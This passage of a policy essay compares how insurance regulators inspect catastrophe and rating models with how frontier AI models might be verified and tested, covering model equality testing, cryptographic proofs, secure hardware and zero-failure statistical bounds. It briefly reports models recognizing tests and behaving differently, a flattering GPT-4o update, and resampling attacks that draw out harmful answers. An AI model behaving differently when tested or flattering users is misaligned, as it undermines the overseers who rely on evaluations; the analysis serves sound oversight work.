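The commission also publishes spreadsheets of invented buildings for every vendor to run through its model. A wood-frame house built in 1989 and insured for $100,000 appears six times, with deductibles from zero to $10,000. Other sets of buildings vary the year of construction or the number of stories. Another is for comparing a weak house from 1980, with a gable roof and unprotected windows, with a strong one from 2007 whose roof is strapped to its walls.

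These comparisons work like the matched pairs of test quotes in Italy. Expected losses should fall as the deductible rises or the house gets stronger, and a vendor has to explain any results that go the other way. But a model could pass every comparison even if all its loss costs were double what they should be. Vendors therefore also have to show how well the model reproduces the losses from real hurricanes, and run it on the state catastrophe fund's data on insured homes.

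Vendors know most of these tests in advance, so they could adjust a model to pass them. The commission therefore has its inspectors supervise live runs at the vendor's offices. It says these runs are necessary because a vendor could otherwise recalibrate the model "solely for producing desirable results".

### Inspecting a secret model

The inspectors, called the Professional Team, are outside experts in meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computer science who work under state contract. Before the visit, they send the vendor a letter with detailed questions about its submission. On site, they can examine the data, code and every trade secret behind the submission, and the vendor must make available someone responsible for each part of the model.

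The commission found that vendors refused to reveal trade secrets at its public meetings, where competitors were in the audience, but would reveal all of them if the information stayed confidential and under their control. Florida has exempted these secrets from its public records and open meetings laws since 2005, and the commission has built its procedure around that exemption:

- The vendor checks the inspectors' notebooks and removes any page that contains a secret. State staff keep those pages in a sealed envelope.
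- Before leaving, the inspectors confirm that they have deleted all secret material and digital notes from their computers and emptied the recycle bin.
- The vendor can strike secrets from the public report. If the inspectors disagree that something is secret, it goes into a sealed envelope for the commission to open in a closed meeting.
- The inspectors may not discuss the secrets with commission members. Instead, they recommend which ones the vendor should present to the members at the closed meeting.

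The last rule means members hear about the secret parts mainly from the company that wants approval. But the inspectors have already seen the same material, and the commission must suspend its review if the vendor presents anything significantly different.

Even in the closed meeting, the members don't see everything, because the vendor withholds anything that its contracts with other companies forbid it to disclose.

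### What the 2025 inspections found

The team inspected six models in 2025, under the previous edition of the standards, and the commission accepted all six. The inspections took 24 days in total. Verisk's took four days and then a fifth by video. The inspections for KCC, Moody's, Cotality and Impact Forecasting took four days each, and the one for the public model built at Florida International University took three (*KCC Professional Team Report*, *Moody's Professional Team Report*, *CoreLogic/Cotality Professional Team Report*, *IF Professional Team Report* and *FIU Professional Team Report*, all 2025).

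The vendors' side of the work is larger. Verisk's inspection involved 48 people from the company and its outside reviewers, compared with five inspectors and an observer. Verisk submitted its documents on October 29, 2024, and the commission accepted the model on June 12, 2025, about seven and a half months later.

The errors in the KCC and Verisk reports were mostly in the paperwork. Verisk had filled in several forms using the wrong set of historical storms and had left out some required material, including its analyses of Hurricanes Irma and Michael. KCC had left demand surge, the rise in repair costs after a large disaster, out of some of its submitted losses, but the inspectors confirmed that the mistake had not affected KCC's model.

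The inspectors reviewing Verisk's model also wanted to understand the order in which it performs its calculations of wind near the ground, which no test run could easily have shown. They read the source code and found that it matched Verisk's documents, but they had not reached a consensus by the end of the fourth day, partly because of travel schedules, and asked for the extra day. They eventually verified the standards but asked Verisk to explain the method to the commission in the closed meeting.

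Reading the code established that Verisk had built what it described, but couldn't establish whether the method was scientifically right. The reports are also weak evidence of how often inspectors would catch a serious flaw, because nobody plants errors in submissions to test the inspectors.

### The vote and what it certifies

After the closed meeting, the commission votes in public. A model needs a majority vote on every standard. If it fails one, the vendor must appeal within 30 days or wait for the next revision of the standards.

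The acceptance letter lists the exact version of the model, the software platforms it runs on and the options an insurer may select. Acceptance under the 2025 standards will expire on November 1, 2029. The commission's list of accepted models (2026) has separate entries for one version of Moody's model after each of three platform updates between May and August 2026, though the model itself had not changed.

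If a vendor discovers that its customers are using something different from the accepted model, it must tell the commission without delay. A difference of more than 1 percent in the loss cost for any zip code suspends the acceptance immediately, and the vendor has 60 days to fix the problem. Smaller differences require a correction or an explanation.

Florida law refers to "accurate" models without defining the word, so the commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards. It acknowledges that the word cannot mean that a model conforms exactly to known facts. The commission defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results each time without known bias. So an insurer or homeowner learns from the certificate that experts checked the model's workings against current science, but much less about whether its estimate of a once-a-century loss is correct.

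The cycle is slow. The commission adopted its current standards in October 2025, set a submission deadline of November 1, 2026, and plans inspections for January to April 2027 and votes for May to July. That schedule is workable for hurricane models because the science changes gradually, but many frontier models would be out of date before the vote.

### California's wildfire reviews

California long made insurers base their rates on past losses. PropertyCasualty360's *California approves first wildfire catastrophe model* (2025) reports that this approach led to major losses as wildfires intensified. In December 2024, the state adopted rules that let insurers use wildfire catastrophe models in their filings. It also adopted a voluntary procedure for reviewing the models first, called a Pre-Application Required Information Determination (PRID).

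The California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025) describes a review run by a department official called the Model Advisor, who gives the vendor test cases to run. Any person can ask to take part, but participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The review ends with a list of the model information that an insurer must include in a rate filing. That information stays confidential until an insurer files rates that rely on the model, and then becomes public.

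Verisk's wildfire model was the first to complete the department's review, which ran from February 20 to July 24, 2025, and included 13 meetings, according to the *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025). The Model Advisor read confidential documents on the method, watched a demonstration, and tested how the results responded to vegetation, building features and policy terms. The notice does not list source code among the documents. The determination lasts four years unless Verisk makes a substantive change to the model.

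The department finished its review of KCC's model soon afterwards, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and then cleared one from Moody's. But California's procedure can evidently stop a model too. The department ended its review of Cotality's version 22.1 without a determination, while it was still examining how the model simulates fires. It began reviewing version 25.1 in January 2026. In August, Intelligent Insurer's *Third time lucky?* (2026) reported that Cotality was back with a new model, which suggests that version 25.1 had not cleared either.

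Consumer groups object mainly to the secrecy. Consumer Watchdog (2024) argued that Proposition 103, a California ballot measure passed by voters, requires the state to disclose everything an insurer submits for a rate review, with no exception for models. Consumer Federation of America's *Comments of CFA During Workshop Regarding Catastrophe Modeling and Ratemaking* (2024) warned that participants who found deep flaws in a model would be legally barred from disclosing the details. It added that the draft rule did not seem to require any conclusion about whether a model was reliable.

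The procedure partly answers these objections. The listed information becomes public when an insurer relies on it, and the Model Advisor concluded that Verisk's model met the state's standards, but the public explanation is a two-page letter. Florida also protects trade secrets, yet its report on Verisk goes through the standards one at a time, listing the inspectors' questions and describing what they reviewed. A reader can see the inspectors' question about the 25 percent changes and Verisk's answer.

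Consumer Watchdog also complained, in *Commissioner Lara Proposes Minimal Oversight, Secrecy of Black-Box Wildfire Insurance Models*, that no independent panel of experts would approve a model. Public participation is a poor substitute. The outside participants in the second Cotality review were three people from an insurance agency and two from a neighborhood fire-safety group, according to the department's *Initiation of PRID Procedure*. They may know a lot about local fires and homes, but Florida sends people who can check the statistics and the software.

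Consumer Watchdog prefers a model that anyone can examine. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law to create one, and in March 2026 the California Department of Insurance began looking for universities to lead the work. Florida's experience is encouraging because its public hurricane model has passed the same reviews as the private models since the 2006 standards.

### The NAIC's plan for other vendors

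Florida and California examine a handful of catastrophe models, but insurers also buy many other scores and datasets. The NAIC has been drafting a framework for the companies that sell them. It released a first draft for public comment on December 9, 2025 (NAIC, *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group*, 2025). The latest version, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is dated July 8, 2026 and is much narrower.

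| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Types of insurance | All | Property and casualty, such as home and car |
| Uses | Pricing, underwriting, claims, reviews of medical care, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Required before insurers could use the product | Voluntary |
| Where vendors register | With the state | In a shared NAIC registry |

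Under the July draft, a vendor that registers must describe how it governs its data and models, including their purpose, limitations and validation. Every year, a senior leader must attest that this governance works and that the products comply with each state's insurance laws. The vendor must also report material changes and answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. The NAIC would share information marked confidential only with states that have the legal authority to keep it confidential.

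Industry groups had criticized the first draft. Writing for the American Council of Life Insurers in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, Gyger and Bayerle (2026) said they knew of no insurance code that allowed states to create such a registration regime, and proposed a voluntary scheme instead. In comments published with theirs, the health insurers' association AHIP asked how states would keep vendors' information confidential and how long approvals would take. The American InsurTech Council, which represents startups, argued that fixed compliance costs would drive out small vendors and leave the market to large ones.

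In March 2026, the working group still expected to keep registration but was willing to discuss a narrower scope, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). By July, the insurers had won a narrower scope and a voluntary registry.

A voluntary registry will mostly attract vendors that are happy to answer questions. But the July draft still lets a regulator prohibit insurers in its state from using a vendor's product if the vendor withholds information the regulator has requested. This answers much of the objection about legal authority, because the ban applies to insurers, whom the states already regulate. The vendor can send its documents directly to the regulator without revealing them to the insurer.

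The insurer remains responsible for complying with the law and must check that the model suits its own customers. The framework is still a draft.

### When the vendor is a frontier AI developer

A company that builds an underwriting tool on OpenAI's or Google's model is in much the same position as an insurer that uses a score bought from a vendor. It can test the model's outputs, but if a regulator asks what data the developer trained on or which tests the model failed, the company can only pass the question to the developer, which has little reason to reply to one customer among thousands.

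Two of the industry's proposals would have exempted frontier developers from the framework. AHIP asked for an exemption for providers of general-purpose models, naming ChatGPT and Gemini, because those providers would probably give up insurance customers rather than register. The American InsurTech Council suggested a safe harbor for vendors that serve several industries and get less than a quarter of their business from insurance.

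The July draft has no such exemption, but its definitions may have a similar effect. They cover pricing and underwriting models made for insurers, a description that fits the tool better than the general-purpose model underneath it. The company that makes the tool would then have to attest to the governance of a product whose most important component it can't inspect. A regulator might still be able to reach the general-purpose model's developer, because the draft counts a model's output as data when it is used in setting a price.

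The same difficulty now exists in hurricane modeling. Florida's 2025 standards require vendors to document how they use AI, including how the AI models were trained and whether those models are in-house, proprietary or open source. A vendor that uses another company's proprietary model may not know how that company trained it.

Under Florida's approach, a regulator would inspect the developer once, under confidentiality, on behalf of every company that uses the model. This is far more efficient than questioning each customer, but it depends on the regulator's bargaining power. A hurricane modeler needs Florida's approval to sell models for home insurance rates there, whereas a frontier developer could stop serving insurers and lose little. The demand for access would therefore have to come from an authority that can affect much more of the developer's business.

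Inspecting the developer would also cover less of the final product. Florida's insurers may not adjust an accepted hurricane model, but companies that build on a frontier model change the system around it and sometimes the model itself. Somebody would still have to examine each company's changes.

Florida's inspectors can also get explanations of why a model's output changed. When they asked why loss costs had jumped in some counties, Verisk could trace the change to two named hurricanes. An AI developer may be unable to give such an explanation, because no single weight in a neural network accounts for a changed answer in that way.

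## After approval: checking that the model in use is the one reviewed

A regulator approves a rating plan with specific numbers in its tables. If the insurer then charges something else, the approval no longer covers what customers pay. Florida deals with this by naming the exact version of each hurricane model in its acceptance letter. For ordinary rates, states require insurers to file changes, and examiners later check a sample of policies against the filing.

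### Refiling a changed rate

An insurer that wants to change a base rate, a rating factor or a rule files the new pages of its rating plan with supporting evidence. The state's filing law determines whether the insurer has to wait before using them. The insurer then normally applies the new plan to new customers from one date and to existing customers as their policies renew. Two versions can therefore be in use for months, and anyone checking a premium has to know which one applied when the policy began.

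Checking that the model in use is the one reviewed is manageable with a GLM, because its factors stay fixed until the insurer changes them. If a model kept learning from each day's claims, the insurer would have no fixed table to file.

The inputs are harder to check. Suppose the filed factor is 0.90 for customers with a vendor's score of 700 or more, and 1.15 for everyone else. The vendor releases a new version that scores the same people 20 points lower. A customer who drops from 710 to 690 now pays 1.15/0.90 = 1.28 times as much, although the insurer's table hasn't changed. A regulator can catch this only if the filing identifies the version of the score and somebody reports the change.

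### Recalculating issued policies

A market conduct examination is a state's inspection of how an insurer treats its customers, including how it sells policies, sets premiums and pays claims. To check the premiums, examiners typically work like this:

1. They ask the insurer for a list of the policies it issued or renewed in a given period.
2. They draw a sample and collect each customer's application, driving record and other rating information.
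3. They look up the factors in the plan that applied on that date, and recalculate the premium.
4. They compare the result with what the customer paid, and ask the insurer to explain any difference.

The NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook*, the standard manual for these examinations, uses benchmark error rates of 7 percent for claims and 10 percent for most other practices. A higher rate suggests a general business practice rather than isolated mistakes. Ten percent is generous for a calculation with one right answer. An insurer with 500,000 policies could charge 50,000 wrong premiums without exceeding it.

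Unlike a clerk with a rate book, software repeats the same mistake for every customer the faulty rule applies to and gets everyone else right. If a wrong factor affects one customer in 200, a random sample of 100 policies will miss it with probability 0.995^100, or about 61 percent. But one error is enough to expose the faulty rule, and the insurer can then reprice every affected policy and refund the exact difference.

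Recalculation can miss charges that never pass through the pricing formula. In *Mercury Insurance Company v. Lara* (2019), a California appeals court upheld a $27.6 million penalty for such charges. The state's insurance commissioner had found that people selling Mercury's car insurance added fees, typically $50 to $150, to the approved premium. Independent brokers may charge such fees, but the commissioner found that these sellers were Mercury's agents, so the fees counted as premium and the total was an unapproved rate. The fine was $150 for each of about 184,000 transactions between 1999 and 2004, and the appeals court ruled 15 years after the last one.

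An examiner who recalculates premiums also takes the filed plan as correct. If the plan itself overcharges a neighborhood, every policy there can pass.

### The filed-rate doctrine

Under the filed-rate doctrine, courts often refuse to award damages to customers who claim that a filed or approved rate was too high.

The filed rate doctrine comes from railroad regulation. In *Keogh v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1922), a shipper accused railroads of conspiring to raise freight rates. The US Supreme Court refused to award damages because the federal regulator had approved the rates. To calculate the shipper's loss, a court would have had to guess what lower rate the regulator would have accepted. Damages would also have given one shipper a discount that its competitors did not get.

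The doctrine lets an insurer sell policies without worrying that a jury will later choose a different price. In return, the insurer has to charge the filed rate, so the doctrine doesn't help a company that loads the wrong rate table.

Customers bear the cost if the regulator misses something. In *Rothstein v. Balboa Insurance Company* (2015), homeowners sued over insurance that their loan servicer had bought for them after their own cover lapsed. They said the insurer had effectively paid the servicer kickbacks, which inflated the price. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims because regulators had approved the rates. The court did not decide whether the homeowners had paid too much.

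Customers may still be able to complain to the insurance department. A California appeals court held in *MacKay v. Superior Court* (2010) that people who object to an approved rate must take their objection to the commissioner, and that a court can then review the commissioner's decision. But a successful complaint may change only future prices. In *State Farm General Insurance Company v. Lara* (2021), another California appeals court held that the commissioner could not order refunds of premiums collected under a previously approved rate.

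Courts disagree about whether the doctrine requires a real review. In *Brown v. Ticor Title Insurance Company* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to title insurance rates that had taken effect without meaningful state review. But in *McCray v. Fidelity National Title Insurance Company* (2012), another federal appeals court held that it was enough for the insurers to have filed their rates with an agency that had the power to review them.

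Under the *McCray* approach, a rate that no official has read can get the same protection as one approved after months of objections. The *Brown* approach seems better because it protects insurers only when the state has done the work that justifies the protection. A legislature that wanted an AI certificate to protect developers from lawsuits would face the same choice.

### The NAIC's questions about AI

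Insurers also use AI to handle claims, detect fraud and answer customers, and a rate filing covers little of this. The NAIC has been developing a standard set of questions about these systems. In 2026 it renamed the document from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the new name was meant to reduce confusion about the document's purpose, since it is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

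NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* has four optional exhibits, which a regulator can shorten or adapt.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business; the number of models that affect consumers or finances, by type; a list of models |
| B | An account of how it governs AI, as a narrative or a checklist |
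| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its version, limits, testing and any past action by regulators |
| D | Which of 24 kinds of data its models use, from aerial images to voice analysis, and where the data came from |

The supplement covers governance and records much more than model behavior. The insurer describes how it tests its models for accuracy, unfair discrimination and declining performance, and gives the date of the last test. The exhibits contain no test cases for the regulator to run and no score a model has to reach. The insurer also sets the criteria for high risk, so Exhibit C could omit a model that the insurer has misjudged. A regulator can guard against this by asking for the full list of models and the insurer's risk assessments.

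A later examiner can look for changes by comparing the version number and implementation date in Exhibit C with those of the system in use. But an insurer could fill in the form correctly and change the model the following week.

### The 12-state pilot

Twelve states began trying out the exhibits in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot was to run through September. According to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), minutes of an August meeting, the states had been conferring nearly every week. Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire.

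In *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, the law firm Foley advised insurers to treat a request as an early-stage examination, since their answers could affect how regulators judged their risk. States planned to use their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, and could make participation mandatory. Foley also knew of regulators who had promised companies not to use the pilot to enforce compliance. That promise probably encourages candor, but it makes the pilot a weaker test of how insurers will answer when a bad answer could lead to a fine.

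Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had criticized the project heavily before it began. The American Council of Life Insurers wanted to exclude algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. According to NAIC minutes, regulators refused because such algorithms still influence the people who decide. That seems right, since an adjuster who accepts nearly every recommendation adds little protection. In comments published by the NAIC, one group suggested that the NAIC's privacy working group might be a better place for Exhibit D's questions about data.

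The regulators changed the document in response to the pilot. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a summary of the changes in version 5.0, lists a clearer definition of materiality, an explicit request for a list of models, and new questions about explaining a model's decisions and overseeing vendors. Exhibit A now counts GLMs separately from generative AI and other machine learning, so a regulator can stop after Exhibit A if a company uses only simple or low-risk models.

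The NAIC planned a 30-day comment period on version 5.0 and a 14-day one on version 6.0, and aimed to adopt version 7.0 at its fall meeting. Some pilot states have also acted on their own. In November, Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported that California's department was asking insurers how they use AI. In December, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that Connecticut's proposal included ongoing testing and would require insurers to have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. Ongoing testing would bring oversight closer to what the models actually do, although much would depend on who runs the tests and who sees the results.

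At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, said regulators should want a company to be able to give an example of a person who challenged an AI system's result or stopped the process. Imsirovic considered a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change weak evidence of control. Insurers' most consistent answer was that a human is in the loop, but most gave this answer in conversation, and Imsirovic had seen little documentation to support it.

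### How a frontier model changes under the same name

Imsirovic also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested frontier models on simulated multi-step cyberattacks, raising their computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by 59 percent without retraining. An examiner who tested them at the lower budget would have underestimated what the same weights could do.

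Developers also replace the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found it had become excessively flattering. The company began withdrawing the update within days, and users saw the same product name throughout. Some developers offer business customers dated versions of a model, which reduces the problem if the developer keeps each version fixed.

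Changing a model's written instructions can change its behavior just as quickly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and then began publishing them. Outsiders can read the official text, but they can't easily confirm that the live system uses it.

Sometimes a model's behavior changes without the developer intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that served its Claude models, which an inspector who checked only the weights would have missed. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, affecting 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another occasionally made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters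 into English answers. Anthropic took weeks to diagnose the faults, even with full access to its own systems.

An examiner can't simply repeat the insurance method and recalculate a sample of answers, because the same model can give different answers to the same request even with random sampling turned off. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending one request 1,000 times to an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

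The answers differed because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds up numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, which occasionally changes the next word and, with it, the rest of the answer. When the team rewrote the software so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. An examiner can therefore recalculate a neural network's answers, but only if the developer runs slower software and gives the examiner the weights or supervised access to them.

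### Model Equality Testing

Outsiders without that access can compare answers statistically. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) to check companies that run other developers' open-weight models and sell access to them. Such a company might quantize the model (store its weights with less precision) to save money, or alter it in some other way, without telling customers.

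The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources: the company's service, and a reference copy of the model that the tester runs. The test then measures whether answers from different sources are less alike than answers from the same source. If x and x′ are answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k scores the similarity of two answers, the measure is

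MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and E means the average over random answers. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The reference copy answers "yes" 70 percent of the time, and the service 50 percent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and one from each match with probability 0.5. So

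MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

The gap would be zero if both sources answered "yes" equally often. For longer answers, k can count the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. Small samples differ by chance even when the models are identical, so the tester must also estimate how large a gap chance would produce, for example by shuffling the answers between the two sources many times and measuring the gap after each shuffle.

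With an average of 10 answers per prompt, a test of this kind detected the median alteration, out of a range of them, 77.4 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had run faithful copies, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two.

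Harmless choices of software can change the answers, so a difference does not prove the service was worse or dishonest. Passing is also limited evidence, because the test covers only the chosen prompts and might miss a change that affects a few rare requests.

The larger obstacle for frontier models is getting a reference copy, because nobody outside the developer can run a closed model independently. An examiner would need either access to a copy the developer had kept unchanged since the review or enough saved answers from the review to compare against. A dishonest developer might also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the approved model, so an examiner would do better to mix them with ordinary traffic.

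### Cryptographic proofs of model identity

Cryptography makes it possible to check a model's identity without a reference copy. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that binds the developer to specific weights without revealing them. The developer can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an output, showing that the committed weights produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

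The difficulty is the cost. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, in *zkLLM* (2024), produced such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Each took up to 15 minutes to generate, though the proof itself was smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need

15 × 1,000/13 ≈ 1,150 minutes,

or about 19 hours, for one proof. Better methods and more processors would reduce this, but a developer serving millions of people could not afford anything close to it for every answer.

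The developer might not have to prove that every answer came from the reviewed model. It could record a commitment to each answer as it goes out, and an examiner could later choose a few at random and demand proofs for those. This would resemble a market conduct examination, in which the insurer doesn't know beforehand which policies the state will recalculate. Both methods could miss rare departures from what was approved.

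Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes, so the standing instructions have to be part of the proven input, and any filter needs its own proof. The examiner also has to record the commitment during the original review, or the proof will identify a model that nobody examined. Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, so the developer has to either serve a version of the model that uses the same arithmetic or accept that the proof describes a close approximation of the model in use.

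Secure hardware is a much faster alternative. Some processors can sign a statement about the software they have loaded, and with suitable software the statement can also cover the model's weights. The examiner then has to trust the chipmaker and whoever has physical control of the machine. In October 2025, the TEE.fail paper showed that someone with physical access could extract signing keys from secure Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A developer that owns its data centers has that access, so an examiner who relied on these signatures would also need to inspect or seal the servers.

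## What a finite number of queries can establish

An examiner who can confirm that the model in use is the one they tested still has to decide how much the tests established. If the model failed 20 of 10,000 tests, the examiner can estimate a failure rate of 0.2 percent. A model that failed none is harder to judge, because the same method gives an implausible estimate of zero.

Surgeons face this problem when they report a series of operations without a death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds them that a complication they haven't seen can still happen and recommends a rule of thumb that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983.

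### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the unknown probability that the model fails a test. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. The examiner looks for the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all n queries drawn independently at random from some distribution, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate over that distribution is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This bound is close to 3/n when n is large, because ln(1 − p) is then about −p and ln 0.05 is about −3. A model with a higher failure rate would have had a more than 95 percent chance of failing at least once.

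After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate at that bound would mean about 300,000 failures a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, and a single failure among them would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

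The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The 95 percent is also not the chance that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that chance, the examiner has to say how likely each rate seemed before the tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend doing so, and warn that a deliberately cautious upper bound can backfire when people use it in later decisions.

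Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose an examiner thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent, and the model then passes 520 tests. The probability of the higher rate falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, passing the same number of tests lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44 percent.

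The next table uses Kaur's figures to show the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes every test, and the number of tests needed to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
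| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Kaur examined eight public test sets for model safety, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. Kaur concludes that such sets are large enough to test for common kinds of harm, but several orders of magnitude too small to test for rare, catastrophic ones.

### Independence, realism, scoring and consistency

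The bound assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, that the examiner scores every answer correctly, and that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. All four assumptions can fail for a frontier model.

Test prompts are rarely independent, because people often write a few templates and reword them. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 clean tests then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,000. Kaur treats this correction as a rough approximation, but clustering does make a clean record weaker evidence.

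Even published results can leave the unit of testing unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate of harmful responses, which is what matters to users.

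The tests also have to resemble real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that important inputs must appear among the tests in proportion to how often they will occur. This is easier for a machine with a narrow job. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the example of a car that drives itself for a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably less than one per million miles, but only in the same operating conditions. (The confidence in that figure is only 63 percent. At 95 percent, the bound is three per million miles.)

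Nobody knows in advance what people will ask a frontier model, and their questions change as they find new uses for it. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity between texts, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the tests are unlike real attacks. But without some link between the tests and real use, passing every test puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

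Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model they were testing. They estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million tries, but 28 percent of the time for the worst rewording.

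An examiner also can't easily tell how much of this space the tests have covered. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that AI systems have no meaningful coverage criteria, so running more tests, or more varied ones, does not increase confidence by a known amount. A reviewer of an insurance rating plan can at least count the possible combinations.

Scoring millions of answers requires an automated judge, usually another AI model, and such judges make mistakes. If the judge misses a third of the failures, the bound on the failure rate rises by half, from 3 in 10,000 to 4.5 in 10,000. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms in three million tests, and people would have to check them all to find out whether the model had failed any tests.

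Finally, some models can recognize a test and behave differently in it. A test also differs from real use when the examiner collects one answer per prompt with random sampling turned off, because users get randomly sampled answers and can ask again. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, no random sampling | 10,000 random answers |
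|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An attacker can write a script that asks the same question 10,000 times, though few people will do that by hand. The standard test missed the harmful answers because it was too small.

### Tasks with many steps

Frontier models also act as agents, which carry out a task through a long series of steps. If 10,000 clean tests bound the failure rate of a single step at 3 in 10,000, a task of 500 steps could still fail with a probability of

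1 − 0.9997^500 ≈ 14 percent.

Even this assumes that the steps fail independently. In practice, an early mistake changes the files, messages or web pages the agent handles next, so later steps may take place in situations the examiner never tested.

The safer method is to count a whole task as one test, but three million one-hour tasks would take about 340 years to run one after another. A developer could run many at once, but someone would still have to decide whether each one had gone well, and the harm might be a single command among hundreds.

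Examiners can also be too pessimistic when they combine results. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of thumb becomes even more conservative when people combine probabilities. Suppose a system has ten independent parts, and each has passed all 300 of its tests. The upper bound on each part's failure rate is 1 percent, so adding the bounds gives 10 percent for the system. But if all ten parts really failed 1 percent of the time, the chance of 3,000 clean tests would be about one in ten trillion. The system's bound is about 1 percent when calculated from all the tests together.

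### Average-case and worst-case claims

The zero-failure bound supports only average-case claims, which concern how often a model fails across typical uses. It does not support worst-case claims, which cover every possible input, including inputs that an attacker chooses.

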